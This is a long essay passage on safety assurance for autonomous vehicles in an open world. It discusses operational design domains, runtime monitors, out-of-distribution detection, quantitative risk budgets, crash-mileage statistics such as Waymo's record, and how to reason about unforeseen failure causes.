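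Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, attribute the long tail of driving to two difficulties that make each other worse. Driving environments have many variables, so the number of combinations grows very quickly, and the events that matter for safety are so rare that most data contain little information about them. Both difficulties can arise even when every relevant variable is already known.

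Koopman, Kane and Black make a similar distinction between corner cases and edge cases. A corner case is a combination of normal conditions, such as an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the road. An edge case is a rare situation that needs specific attention from the designers. Some corner cases are also edge cases. A light haze that a human driver would hardly notice is also an edge case if it exposes a gap in the training data.

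If the 100,000 types are combinations of five listed dimensions, testers can run every one of them in a simulator, including those that would take 100 billion miles to meet on the road. If the types come from properties outside the list, testers first have to discover those properties. Koopman, Kane and Black point out that simulation can replace the road miles needed to test a rare event, but not the miles of observation needed to discover which rare events matter.

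In either case, the test record would contain about 990 types seen once. To tell the cases apart, the engineers would have to rebuild individual failures in the simulator from their listed values. If the simulated vehicle also fails, the ontology could probably express what went wrong. If it drives through safely every time, either the simulator is inaccurate or the failure depended on something the list leaves out.

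## Completeness within a bounded operational design domain

A company can run a vehicle before it has found every rare failure, provided it restricts where and when the vehicle runs. A campus shuttle that stays on one route will never meet a tram or a motorway slip road, and it will not have to drive in snow if the company keeps it in the garage on snowy days. On this view, the testers need a complete list of scenarios only for the operational design domain (ODD) that the designers chose.

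In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) propose replacing the infinite range of real-world conditions with a defined set of parameters that developers and assessors can evaluate systematically. They expect this to reduce physical testing substantially.

The reply is most convincing if the designers limit the domain to conditions the shuttle has handled safely in tests. If nobody has tested the shuttle at dusk, the company excludes dusk. If a test shows that low sun causes errors in the network, the company excludes low sun until engineers have fixed the problem. A gap in the testing then reduces the shuttle's hours of service without hurting anyone. The argument from endless exceptions depends on the dangerous circumstance being one that can occur where the vehicle operates, and a well-chosen domain is meant to exclude such circumstances.

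### Restrictive and permissive domains

A company can write an ODD in restrictive or permissive mode. These terms come from *OpenODD*, a concept for a machine-readable ODD language by ASAM, an association that sets standards for automotive testing. In restrictive mode, anything the specification does not list is outside the domain, much as the closed-world assumption makes unproved statements false. In permissive mode, anything the specification does not exclude is inside the domain.

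Suppose the shuttle's ontology includes fog, but its specification doesn't mention it. The shuttle is allowed to run in fog in permissive mode but not in restrictive mode. A blank specification allows everything in the ontology in permissive mode and nothing in restrictive mode. ASAM recommends stating numerical limits in either mode, because a permissive specification that omits lane width would allow a lane 1.5 metres wide.

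Both modes classify every situation, since ASAM requires the language to place each one either inside or outside the domain. Both can also be complete relative to the ontology, meaning that every listed attribute has a status. ASAM claims no more than this and considers absolute completeness impossible in an open context. It cites a British taxonomy of ODD attributes, which states that such a list can never be exhaustive.

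The two modes differ over conditions the ontology has no term for. ASAM quotes a 2020 argument from MUSICC, a project to build a shared scenario catalogue, that a restrictive definition clearly places such conditions outside the domain, because engineers are unlikely to have designed a system for a feature they did not foresee. Under a permissive definition, the status of these conditions is unclear.

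We therefore can't claim relevance completeness for a permissive ODD, because it allows the yellow coat, or at best leaves it undecided, and the shuttle fails to brake. We seem able to claim it for a restrictive ODD, because any factor that could matter is either on the list or outside the domain.

But this makes the domain far too small. Every real pedestrian has shoes, a hairstyle and perhaps a bag that the ontology does not mention. If any unlisted feature puts a situation outside the ODD, the pedestrian in blue is outside it too, and the shuttle can never operate. The company could exclude only unlisted features that affect safety, but then somebody has to know which ones they are, and the restriction was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

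ASAM also gives a narrower rule that avoids this difficulty. In its T-junction example, restrictive mode excludes attributes that are in the ontology but missing from the specification. Engineers can apply that rule, but it does not exclude clothing if the ontology omits it.

### A boundary in the list's own vocabulary

A vehicle also has to determine, while driving, whether it is still inside its ODD. In Shakeri's formal account, each statement in a specification compares an attribute with a value, and the comparison is true or false at a given time and place. A monitor can evaluate these statements one by one. This leads to an objection:

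1. An ODD specification can set limits only on attributes that its ontology contains.
2. Some factor outside the ontology can make the vehicle behave unsafely.
3. That factor can appear while every listed attribute stays within its limits.
4. A monitor that only compares listed attributes with their limits will then detect no exit from the domain.

A vehicle that relies on such a monitor can therefore drive into danger with no sign that it has left its domain. The first and last premises follow from how specifications and monitors work. The second is plausible for learned perception, as the IIHS tests of reflective clothing suggest. Whether the third holds depends on the site, and a company can sometimes address it.

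A restrictive definition of the ODD may exclude the woman in the yellow coat, but this does not answer the objection, because the shuttle still drives towards her. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) distinguish three outcomes when an automated vehicle reaches the edge of its domain. The vehicle can hand over control as planned, detect the edge and begin to stop, or fail to perceive the edge and carry on. If a fault occurs after the vehicle has left its domain without perceiving the edge, they write, luck may determine whether it can still reach a low-risk stop.

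Automated valet parking shows how a sophisticated monitor can have this limitation. A driver leaves the car at a handover point, and the car finds a space by itself. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, start from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian hidden by another object. They trace its causes and turn them into measurable attributes, including fog, rain, speed and lighting. While the car drives, a probabilistic model combines these measurements with uncertainties about the network and its data into a confidence score.

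They also used an algorithm to redraw the boundaries from simulation records. When the sun is low and visibility is below about 4.8 kilometres, one of its rules puts dim vehicle lighting inside the domain and brighter lighting outside, which few experts would have guessed. But they do not list clothing as an attribute, so changing a pedestrian's coat would not alter the environmental measurements behind the score.

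### Fences and platform doors

A physical barrier changes what can reach the vehicle, whereas a written limit leaves the surroundings unchanged and depends on a person or device to notice a breach.

Many driverless metro lines have doors along the platform edge that open only when a train is standing behind them. The doors keep passengers off the track, whatever they are wearing, and would also stop a suitcase, a delivery robot or a solid object engineers have no name for. The metro company doesn't need to list these things, because any of them would have to get past the doors to reach the track.

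A boundary on a digital map can keep the shuttle on the campus, but it does not stop anything else from entering.

Barriers also have gaps. A passenger could become trapped between the platform door and the train, and maintenance crews have to work on the track. A fence around a depot does not keep out snow, glare or birds, and new staff uniforms may cause the network to make errors. Engineers therefore still need to list the ways past a barrier. They can check that list by walking along the barrier, but they have no comparable way to inspect a neural network for gaps.

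Rules that people enforce are a weaker substitute. A depot could require grey overalls and have a guard turn away anyone in yellow, but only after someone realised that clothing mattered.

A barrier also does little about the people it has to let in. A closed car park can exclude passing traffic, but customers still have to walk to and from their cars. The bounded-domain reply is most credible for a metro line or a sealed warehouse, where the barrier separates people from the machine. A company that wants to run robotaxis on ordinary streets can't use this solution, because its vehicles are meant to share those streets with everyone else.

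### When it pays to extend a world model

Without a barrier, engineers must decide how much of the surroundings to model. *Does It Pay to Extend the Perimeter of a World Model?* (Damm and Finkbeiner, 2011) gives a formal test for whether adding another phenomenon to the model could improve the system's decisions. The world model is a graph whose nodes are states of the world and whose edges show how the system's actions and outside disturbances lead from one state to another. The perimeter is the finite set of environmental variables that the model restricts. Variables outside it may take any value.

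Damm and Finkbeiner illustrate the test with a system that warns of obstacles and can brake. Its first objective is to stay safe and its second is to avoid braking. After a warning, the car may become unsafe unless it brakes, and sudden tyre damage can make it unsafe even if it does. No strategy can guarantee safety, so they ask which of three does best: never braking, braking only after a warning, or braking all the time.

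The simplest model leaves out lanes, so a warning may be about an obstacle in another lane. Braking may be needless, but not braking may cause a crash, so neither choice is best in every case. A second model includes lanes, and the car receives a warning only if the obstacle is in its own lane. Adding lanes is useful because braking is then the best response to a warning.

The formal criterion is "remorsefree dominance". Let C(σ, s) be the set of outcomes that strategy s can produce under a sequence of disturbances σ. Strategy t dominates strategy s if:

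∀σ ∀c ∈ C(σ, t) ∃c′ ∈ C(σ, s) such that c meets the objectives at least as well as c′

A world model is optimal if it allows a strategy that dominates all others of the same class and would still dominate them however engineers refined the model. Damm and Finkbeiner prove that an algorithm can check whether a model is optimal. This check seems to test for relevance completeness, because a positive result means that no refinement could reveal a better strategy.

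However, the result covers only refinements that are consistent with the existing model, meaning that everything that can happen in the refined model must already be possible in the simpler one. In both models of the braking system, the car can become unsafe only after a warning. A pedestrian in a yellow coat who triggers no warning would make the car unsafe directly, so a model that includes her contradicts the old one and does not count as a refinement. The model with lanes is still optimal in the formal sense, even though it does not include this case.

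Engineers could allow for her by adding an edge labelled "collision without warning". The model would then probably fail the test, because in some refinements the car should have braked without a warning and in others it should not have. The engineers would learn that some further variable could help, but not which one. The method is useful for deciding whether a known candidate, such as lanes, belongs in the model. Damm and Finkbeiner do not claim more than this, and they regard an all-encompassing model as "of philosophical interest only".

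### Assumptions that a vehicle can monitor

*Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) addresses the case where engineers do not know all the variables. Seshia proposes analysing the vehicle to find out what it needs from its surroundings, and expressing those needs in quantities the vehicle can measure.

The real requirement, Φ*, might be that the car never touches any object. Because the engineers cannot name every object, they replace it with a requirement Φ about the car's own state, its sensor readings and its outputs. They then look for an assumption Ψ, in the same terms, for which they can prove:

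Ψ ⇒ Φ

The proof has to hold in every environment that fits a model of the sensors. Ψ should also be as weak as possible, easy to check while the car is driving, and likely to fail early enough for the car to react.

In Seshia's example, an automated car travels at 20 metres per second beside a line of slower cars, any of which might pull out. The automated car needs 40 metres to stop. Any sideways drift must stay below 1 metre per second for the nearest car, A, and below 0.5 for the next, B. The three cars ahead of them need no limit because they are beyond the braking distance. The automated car checks these conditions every few milliseconds. The figures are rough because Seshia allows two seconds for a stop that would take four under steady braking, so the safe limits should be somewhat lower.

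This method is attractive because nobody has to list the reasons a driver might swerve. A burst tyre, a text message and a wasp in the car all appear as sideways speed.

Seshia worked out these conditions by hand, but he also describes an algorithm for simpler cases. It treats the surroundings as an opponent trying to make the system fail and maps the opponent's winning moves as a graph. It then cuts the graph at least T steps before any failure, and each cut edge becomes an assumption. In one example, car A has to keep car B in view while car C may block it. With T = 1, the algorithm produced three assumptions about where B and C would not move next. If an assumption proves false, the human driver gets at least one step's notice. The example divides the road into ten squares, and Seshia acknowledges that the method is hard to scale.

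A proof of Ψ ⇒ Φ guarantees nothing about Φ when Ψ is false. In logic, an "if … then" statement with a false first part is true whether the second part is true or false, so the proof remains valid even if the car crashes.

| Assumption Ψ | What the proof guarantees | What the car can do |
|---|---|---|
| True | Φ holds | Carry on |
| False, and the monitor detects it in time | Nothing about Φ | Switch to a weaker requirement, such as slowing down |
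| False, and the monitor does not detect it | Nothing about Φ | Carry on, unaware of the danger |

*Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* argues that verification before release does not guarantee error-free operation, because engineers can't confirm assumptions about the environment until they know what the environment is. Monitoring after release is meant to check those assumptions.

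The shuttle shows when this works. Rearranging the formula for its stopping gap gives a limit on t, the delay before the brakes take effect:

t < (d − v²/(2μg)) / v

In the testers' worst case, the brakes must take effect within about 0.98 seconds of the pedestrian stepping out. This is a good assumption to monitor because it covers every cause of delay, including those nobody has thought of. But monitoring it requires detecting when she steps out. If the shuttle relies only on the network that fails to recognise her, the timer never starts. A second sensor that reacts to any solid object could start it.

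Seshia's example includes a sensor of this kind, a lidar he assumes is perfect. His measurable requirement covers only objects that the sensors detect, and he states that it can replace the real requirement only if meeting it guarantees that the real one is met. He expects sensors to be easier to model than surroundings because there are far fewer types of sensor. That is reasonable for a laser pulse returning from a solid surface, but less so for a camera whose images go to a trained network, because the model would have to include how coats affect the network's output.

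### Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Engineers could instead use out-of-distribution detection, in which the vehicle detects unfamiliar inputs without anyone having to specify beforehand what makes them unfamiliar. This would avoid the vocabulary problem if it worked reliably.

Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked under what conditions an algorithm can learn to do this. During training the algorithm sees only examples from a familiar distribution, D_in. In use, a share α of its inputs comes from another distribution, D_out, of which it has seen no examples:

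D_α = (1 − α)D_in + αD_out

A task is learnable if, with enough training examples, an algorithm's error rate will with high probability come arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable rate. In ordinary supervised learning, this guarantee can hold for every possible distribution. Fang, Li and Liu (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that out-of-distribution detection has no such universal guarantee and is learnable only under special conditions. They add that some assumptions behind their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice.

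If familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, no detector can separate them perfectly. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detection can be unlearnable even when the two do not overlap, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Suppose the training images contain coats with brightness values of 10, 20 and 30. A coat with a value of 15 could be an ordinary coat missing from the training images, or it could be something new. More examples would narrow the gaps between the values but not close them.

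Garov and Chaudhuri also show that detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. If the familiar inputs also lie within a bounded region, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples they need. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data often have properties like these.

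The distance condition is easy to meet for the shuttle's camera, but hard to make useful. Any two different digital frames differ by at least one step of brightness in one pixel, so τ can be slightly smaller than that. But the detector would then accept only frames identical to one in the training set and reject nearly everything the camera recorded. To use a larger τ, engineers need a measure of distance that puts a yellow coat further from the training images than a blue coat seen from a new angle. Raw pixel values probably won't work, since turning the camera slightly changes far more of the image than changing a coat. To choose a better measure, engineers still have to decide which differences are relevant.

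Most practical detectors reuse a network trained for some other task. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this is a mistake. One family of methods measures the network's uncertainty about which label to choose, and another measures how far the network's internal features for an image are from those for the training images, but neither measures whether the image is novel. A network that can only tell cats from dogs may label an aeroplane as one of them with high confidence if the aeroplane has the features the network uses to separate the two.

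In one experiment, a network was trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested on dogs. A standard distance-based detector of unfamiliar images scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because training had not required the network to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats. In larger networks, keeping only the features that best exposed a particular set of unfamiliar images improved detection by more than ten percentage points on average, but features chosen for one set made detection worse on others. Engineers could build a much better detector if they knew what kind of novelty to expect, but they could then also have included it in the scenario list.

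This evidence concerns image classifiers, and Garov and Chaudhuri note that detectors perform reasonably well on several benchmarks. A detector may well catch a flooded road or a camera covered in mud. The yellow coat is harder to detect. Koopman describes a system that learned from its training data to classify anything yellow as a road sign, and such a system could misclassify the coat with high confidence.

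False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. At 30 frames per second, one false alarm in 10,000 frames would mean one about every five and a half minutes on average. Most unfamiliar things, such as a new mural on the library, are also harmless, and a shuttle that stopped for all of them would stop too often to be useful to passengers.

### Stopping or asking a person

A vehicle that has detected a problem can stop or ask a person for help. Koopman argues that robotaxi companies already depend on remote assistants in unusual situations. He thinks this can be safe, but only if four conditions hold:

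1. The vehicle knows when to ask for help.
2. The assistant understands the situation, which may include what happened before the request.
3. The assistant has enough time and control over the vehicle to resolve the problem.
4. Training, monitoring and other precautions keep the assistant's own dangerous mistakes rare, because the vehicle often cannot correct them.

Koopman considers the first condition far from met, since machine learning tends to be overconfident in unusual situations. The yellow coat case fails it because the network detects nothing that would trigger a request for help. It would probably fail the third condition too. At 15 km/h, the shuttle covers the 20 metres to the pedestrian in 4.8 seconds, but a remote assistant may need tens of seconds just to understand the scene. Remote help is better suited to a vehicle that has already stopped, for example in front of a closed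 road.

A vehicle that relies on a remote operator outside its operational design domain (ODD) still needs a fallback in case the connection fails. Brettin and colleagues describe a car that reaches a construction site outside its ODD and calls a remote operator to guide it through. If the connection fails halfway, the automated system has to take over in a place it wasn't designed for. It might hit a construction worker, or brake so hard that another vehicle runs into it.

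Braking in a straight line is not a reliable answer. In earlier simulations, several of the same researchers varied how hard a disconnected car braked on an urban road and how quickly the driver behind reacted, and concluded that the strategy could be unsafe there. They also cite BSI Flex 1886, a British standard for remotely operated vehicles, under which stopping in a straight line is "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in ...". In their view, a stop counts as a minimal risk manoeuvre only if the vehicle takes its surroundings into account.

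Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can still stop safely without a connection, using a dedicated system if necessary. This reduces the task from driving through the construction site to stopping safely in it, which is easier to specify and test. But the vehicle or the operator may also fail to notice the boundary of this new domain. Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that the design of the stopping system could again have to deal with an unlimited variety of real-world problems.

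The German Road Traffic Act requires autonomous vehicles to recognise their system limits and to put themselves into a state of minimal risk when they reach one. A law can't supply the means to do this, however. A manufacturer can show that its vehicle does it for known limits, such as heavy rain or a closed road, but can't test whether the vehicle recognises a limit that nobody has discovered.

A company can, however, choose a domain in which stopping is nearly always safe. At 25 km/h the shuttle needs 6 to 12 metres to stop, depending on friction, and on a campus path the only traffic behind it may be a cyclist. Stopping in a motorway lane is far more dangerous. In a low-speed domain, it is therefore reasonable to brake for any solid object in the way, whether or not the network recognises it. That rule would protect the woman in the yellow coat, but the shuttle would occasionally stop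 for a drifting plastic bag.

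## Completeness up to an acceptable residual risk

Even a shuttle that brakes for every solid object will sometimes injure somebody, as buses and lifts do. Cities let buses run although nobody can list every way a passenger might get hurt. A second reply to the open-world problem is that safety requires a limit on total harm, whatever its causes, so a company can leave its list of causes unfinished if it can show that the total is small enough.

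A company could try to show that the residual risk is acceptable by adding up estimated risks before a vehicle goes into service, or by counting crashes on the road.

### A budget for injuries

Engineers who follow ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in vehicle electronics, list hazards and the situations in which each could cause an accident, then derive safety goals from the list. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) argues that this method doesn't suit automated vehicles because the number of situations is virtually infinite. A vehicle's own decisions also affect which situations it gets into. For example, if it keeps well back from the car ahead, it will rarely need to brake hard.

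They start from outcomes instead. Their quantitative risk norm divides outcomes into consequence classes, such as light injuries and deaths, and sets a maximum frequency for each. Engineers then sort incidents into types, mainly by who is involved and how fast the impact is. The types must not overlap, and together they must include every incident that could happen. Each type gets its own maximum frequency, and staying below it is a safety goal. If f(ν, Iₖ) is the frequency with which incidents of type Iₖ lead to consequence ν, and F(ν) is the limit for that consequence, the vehicle meets the norm when:

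f(ν, I₁) + f(ν, I₂) + … + f(ν, Iₙ) < F(ν), for every consequence class ν

An invented budget for the campus shuttle, per 100 million kilometres, might look like this:

| Incident type | Allowed incidents | Light injury | Moderate injury | Severe injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a pedestrian or cyclist below 10 km/h | 80 | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Hits a pedestrian or cyclist at 10 km/h or more | 10 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
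| Any other incident that injures somebody | 10 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 33.5 | 1.5 |
| Limit | | 100 | 40 | 2 |

All three totals are below their limits. If the company allowed 120 slow collisions instead of 80, light injuries would rise to 93, which is still acceptable, but moderate injuries would rise to 45.5, which exceeds the limit.

If the shuttle hits the woman in the yellow coat at 15 km/h, the collision belongs in the second row, even if nobody finds out that the coat mattered. This gives the scheme an advantage over a catch-all class defined by causes, such as Kaplan and Garrick's, because investigators can recognise an injury more reliably than a new cause. The scheme is complete by definition, in the sense of exhaustive classification. Its least clear category covers incidents that the vehicle provokes between other road users, which Warg and colleagues admit may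 be hard to define.

### Why the scenarios come back

The budget limits how often the shuttle may hit people, but the company still needs scenarios to show that the shuttle will stay within that limit. Warg and colleagues accept this. They place scenario analysis in the "solution domain", where engineers design a vehicle to meet the goals, because they think the relevant situations depend largely on the design.

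An omitted dimension is just as harmful at this stage. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the shuttle once per kilometre, or 100 million times in 100 million kilometres. In simulation, where everybody wears dark blue, the shuttle fails to brake once in 20 million encounters. The testers therefore predict five collisions, which is half the allowance for the second row. But if yellow coats make the shuttle fail in one out of a hundred real encounters, as assumed earlier, it will fail to brake a million times. Even if nine in ten of these pedestrians jump clear, it will hit 100,000 people.

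Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos, in *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment*, describe a more careful version of this calculation. They use recorded traffic to estimate how often each category of scenario occurs and how its parameters vary. For one category, another car cutting in, they had 6,316 examples from more than 110,000 kilometres of European motorway driving. Simulation then gives the expected harm in each category, and adding the results puts an upper bound on the total:

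total risk ≤ risk(C₁) + risk(C₂) + … + risk(Cₘ)

The two sides are equal if the categories do not overlap. The bound holds only if the categories cover the entire operational design domain (ODD), and Op den Camp and colleagues concede that nobody has a complete overview of the situations a vehicle will meet. Even full coverage would not be enough, because the woman in the yellow coat belongs to an ordinary category whose estimated harm could be far too low. The method also estimates the uncertainty from limited recordings and a limited number of simulations, but that estimate would not reveal a parameter that no simulation varies.

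In *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues propose another option, which is to check the norm while the vehicle is driving. In their example, a pedestrian may step into the road, and a car following close behind may hit the vehicle if it brakes hard. When no car is behind, the vehicle can plan to brake harder to avoid pedestrians better. The calculation requires statistical models of road users' behaviour and of hidden risks, so somebody has to decide what those models include.

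### Counting miles instead of causes

Real driving avoids this difficulty. On the campus, the shuttle encounters yellow coats, and every other property that nobody has listed, as often as they actually occur. If it fails in one encounter out of a hundred, its chance of getting through 300 encounters without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a few hundred real encounters, with an attendant ready to brake, would very probably expose a problem that a million simulated pedestrians in blue could not. Measuring failures this way is the strongest reply to the open-world problem because it requires no ontology.

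The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the rate of an event that has not happened yet. If events are independent and occur at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−λn). This falls to 5% when λn = ln 20, which is approximately 3. The 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore:

λ < 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company needs about 300 million miles without one. If the true rate were higher, the probability of driving that far without a fatal crash would be below 5%. Each fatal crash raises the upper limit on the rate, which is about 3/n after n miles with no fatal crashes, 4.7/n with one and 7.8/n with three.

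The shuttle company tolerates one failure to brake in a million encounters, so it needs three million encounters without a failure. A shuttle that covers 100 kilometres a day would take about 82 years to meet that many pedestrians, and a fleet of 20 would take about four.

### What robotaxi mileage can support

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company publishes its crash rates next to estimates for human drivers in the same areas:

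| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Waymo's percentages imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, where the benchmark predicts about 58. With three events, the 95% upper limit on Waymo's rate is about 2.9 per 100 million miles, less than a seventh of the human rate of 21, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study also found fewer crashes of all kinds, with 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million Waymo miles.

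Deaths are so rare that the same mileage provides much weaker evidence about them. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives averages of one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom. A fleet with no deaths would need about 222 million miles to show a lower death rate than the American average and 576 million for the British one. A single death would raise the American requirement to about 350 million. So a fleet with Waymo's mileage could show that it beats the American average only if nobody had died, and Waymo's table does not separate deaths from serious injuries. The comparison is rough because the national averages count deaths on all roads, whereas Waymo counts its vehicles involved in crashes and compares them with human driving on surface streets.

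When robotaxi companies claimed one to three million miles each, Koopman and Widen thought it might take about a hundred times as many to learn much about deaths. Waymo has now driven roughly that far. It could also try to predict deaths from its less severe crashes, but Koopman and Widen doubt that this would be accurate, because one defective software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes.

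### When past miles stop counting

The 3/n limit applies to the mix of conditions in which the vehicle collected its miles, and crash rates vary widely with those conditions. The human benchmark for serious crashes is about four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, and Koopman and Widen report a gap of about a factor of five between the safest and most dangerous types of road in Pennsylvania. Waymo therefore weights its benchmark by the areas where its vehicles drive, but it cannot yet adjust for the time of day. The cities it serves get no appreciable snow, so its record is not evidence about driving in snow. Likewise, if the shuttle company collected its encounters on dry days and then extended the service to wet ones, the limit would not cover the wet days.

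Software updates are a more serious problem because they can change the vehicle's behaviour everywhere at once. Suppose each version of a robotaxi's software drives 20 million miles before a new one replaces it. A version with no serious crashes over those miles would have an upper limit of 15 serious crashes per 100 million miles, only a little below Waymo's human benchmark of 21. The company can combine the miles of several versions if it can show that the updates left the vehicle's behaviour essentially unchanged. But it would probably show this by running the versions through its existing scenarios, which could miss a new weakness.

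Changes in the surroundings, such as the arrival of reflective sashes, can make old miles misleading. People may also adapt to the vehicles, for example by stepping out in front of a shuttle because it has always stopped. The company could count only recent miles, but having fewer miles would raise the upper limit.

A company also has to decide whether a vehicle is safe enough before letting it drive hundreds of millions of miles among the public. Waymo states that its crash comparison does not settle whether its vehicles are "safe enough", and that it makes that judgment for each release on other evidence, collected before deployment. The crash record can later confirm the judgment or cast doubt on it.

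### Failures shared by a whole fleet

The formula also assumes that crashes are independent, although every vehicle in a fleet may run the same software. Suppose a fleet drives 300 million miles a year, and once a decade a faulty update makes its vehicles fail together and kill 300 people. That is 300 deaths in three billion miles, or ten per 100 million, about seven times the American average. Yet any given year has a 90% chance of passing without such an event. The company would then have driven 300 million miles without a death and would calculate an upper limit of one death per 100 million.

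The calculation goes wrong because it treats every mile as a separate chance for the failure to occur. The risk from faulty updates has to be calculated per update. A company that has released 30 updates without a disaster can conclude only that the risk per update is probably below about 10%. Likewise, the risk from storms, power cuts and network failures has to be calculated per event, and a young fleet has been through very few of these events.

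Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a mild example in which a concert overloaded the mobile phone network in San Francisco and robotaxis stopped on a street unconnected with the event. They ask what would happen after an earthquake. They also cite 74 incidents in which, according to the city's fire department, robotaxis interfered with emergency responders. Nobody has definitively shown that any of these incidents harmed a person, but blocking a fire engine can cause deaths that don't appear in any count of robotaxi crashes.

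The 3/n limit also applies to how often something goes wrong, but the reply requires a limit on total harm. If no single event can harm more than H people, the expected number of people harmed is below 3H/n per mile. H is small for a slow shuttle with eight seats, because it cannot injure many people at once. For thousands of cars that all receive the same update overnight, H is so large that the limit on expected harm stays high even after a very long clean record.

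### A probability for causes nobody can describe

When past miles don't show whether the remaining risk is acceptable, a company might ask its engineers for the probability that some undescribed factor will make the vehicle fail. The philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony discussed a similar question in *Scientific Inference* (1970). A scientist comparing several theories can add a "catch-all hypothesis" that none of them is true. The probabilities then add up to 1, but it is hard to say how evidence should change the probability of the catch-all. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, such as the probability of Mercury's observed orbit under Newton's theory. The catch-all makes no definite prediction from which to calculate the probability of the evidence.

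The shuttle has the same problem. Suppose the engineers give a 10% probability to the hypothesis that an unlisted factor affects the braking, and the shuttle then completes 300 encounters without a failure. For simplicity, assume the shuttle never fails without such a factor. If the factor would cause a failure in one encounter out of 100, the clean record lowers the probability from 10% to about 0.5%. If it would cause a failure in one out of 100,000, the probability stays close to 10%. The engineers can't choose between these results without assuming something about the factor, and by assumption they know nothing about it. Shimony considered leaving the catch-all hypothesis without a numerical probability.

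Economists who study unawareness are more willing to use numbers. In *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013), Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø ask how people should revise their probabilities when they discover a possibility they had never conceived of. Under their axioms, the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities. If the engineers attributed 60% of failures to ice and 40% to glare, and then assign 20% to clothing, ice drops to 48% and glare to 32%, still a ratio of three to two. This rule seems reasonable if the discovery has no bearing on the older causes. It seems less reasonable if the engineers realise they had blamed glare for failures that yellow coats caused, because glare should then lose a larger share of its probability than ice.

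Karni and Vierø's *Awareness of Unawareness* (2017) covers people who suspect they are missing something. It adds an outcome that amounts to "none of the above", and shows that people whose choices satisfy certain axioms act as if they assigned it a probability. So it can be coherent to give a probability to something one can't describe. But the axioms do not determine how large that probability should be, so one engineer could put it at 0.1% and another at 30%, and both could be consistent.

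A company could get a better-founded number from its own history. If four of its last 40 updates caused a kind of failure that nobody had predicted, 10% is a sensible estimate of the chance that the next update will do the same. This approach is similar to the Good-Turing method. It assumes that the next update resembles the earlier ones, and it doesn't measure how much harm the next unpredicted failure would do.

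### Whether less total harm is enough

A company that proved a low total risk might still not have shown that its vehicles are acceptable. In 2017 a German government ethics commission proposed that authorities license automated driving only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving, a standard the industry calls a positive risk balance. Koopman and Widen consider this standard necessary but insufficient.

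Part of their case is that comparing automated cars with the average car can mislead. The average American car is about 12 years old, and its driver may be drunk or driving through snow. A new robotaxi on an empty city street in good weather could easily have fewer crashes without being the better driver. They also describe a "risk subsidy". If a manufacturer fits automatic emergency braking that prevents many crashes, then adds an automated driver that causes some, the car may still be safer than the average car on the road, but it would be even safer with the automated driver switched off. They cite an analysis of one automation feature that needs human supervision, which estimated that the crash rate was 11% higher with the feature on than with it off.

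Their other main objection is about who gets hurt. In one example, automated vehicles halve the number of road deaths, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but all the remaining ones happen because vehicles roll through stop signs. Most people would still want the manufacturer to fix the problem in both cases. American safety regulators also tend to work this way, since they can order a recall over a specific defect without asking whether the vehicle is safer overall.

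Developers reply that delay also leads to deaths. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 report that favoured deploying the technology as soon as it was 10% better than human drivers. Waymo's figures now make this argument much stronger, because Waymo's vehicles had 55 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark predicts. The figures are also evidence against one form of risk transfer, in which passengers become safer at the expense of people outside the car. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% below the benchmark, those that injured cyclists 86% below and those that injured motorcyclists 82% below.

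Harm could still move to a smaller group. Koopman and Widen list several groups that might be at risk, including people who wear distinctive ethnic clothing. For example, a fleet could injure seven pedestrians, all wearing yellow, over a distance in which human drivers would have injured 93 pedestrians. If 2% of pedestrians wear yellow, human drivers would have injured about two people in yellow. The fleet would then be nearly four times as dangerous as human drivers for people in yellow, despite injuring 93% fewer pedestrians overall.

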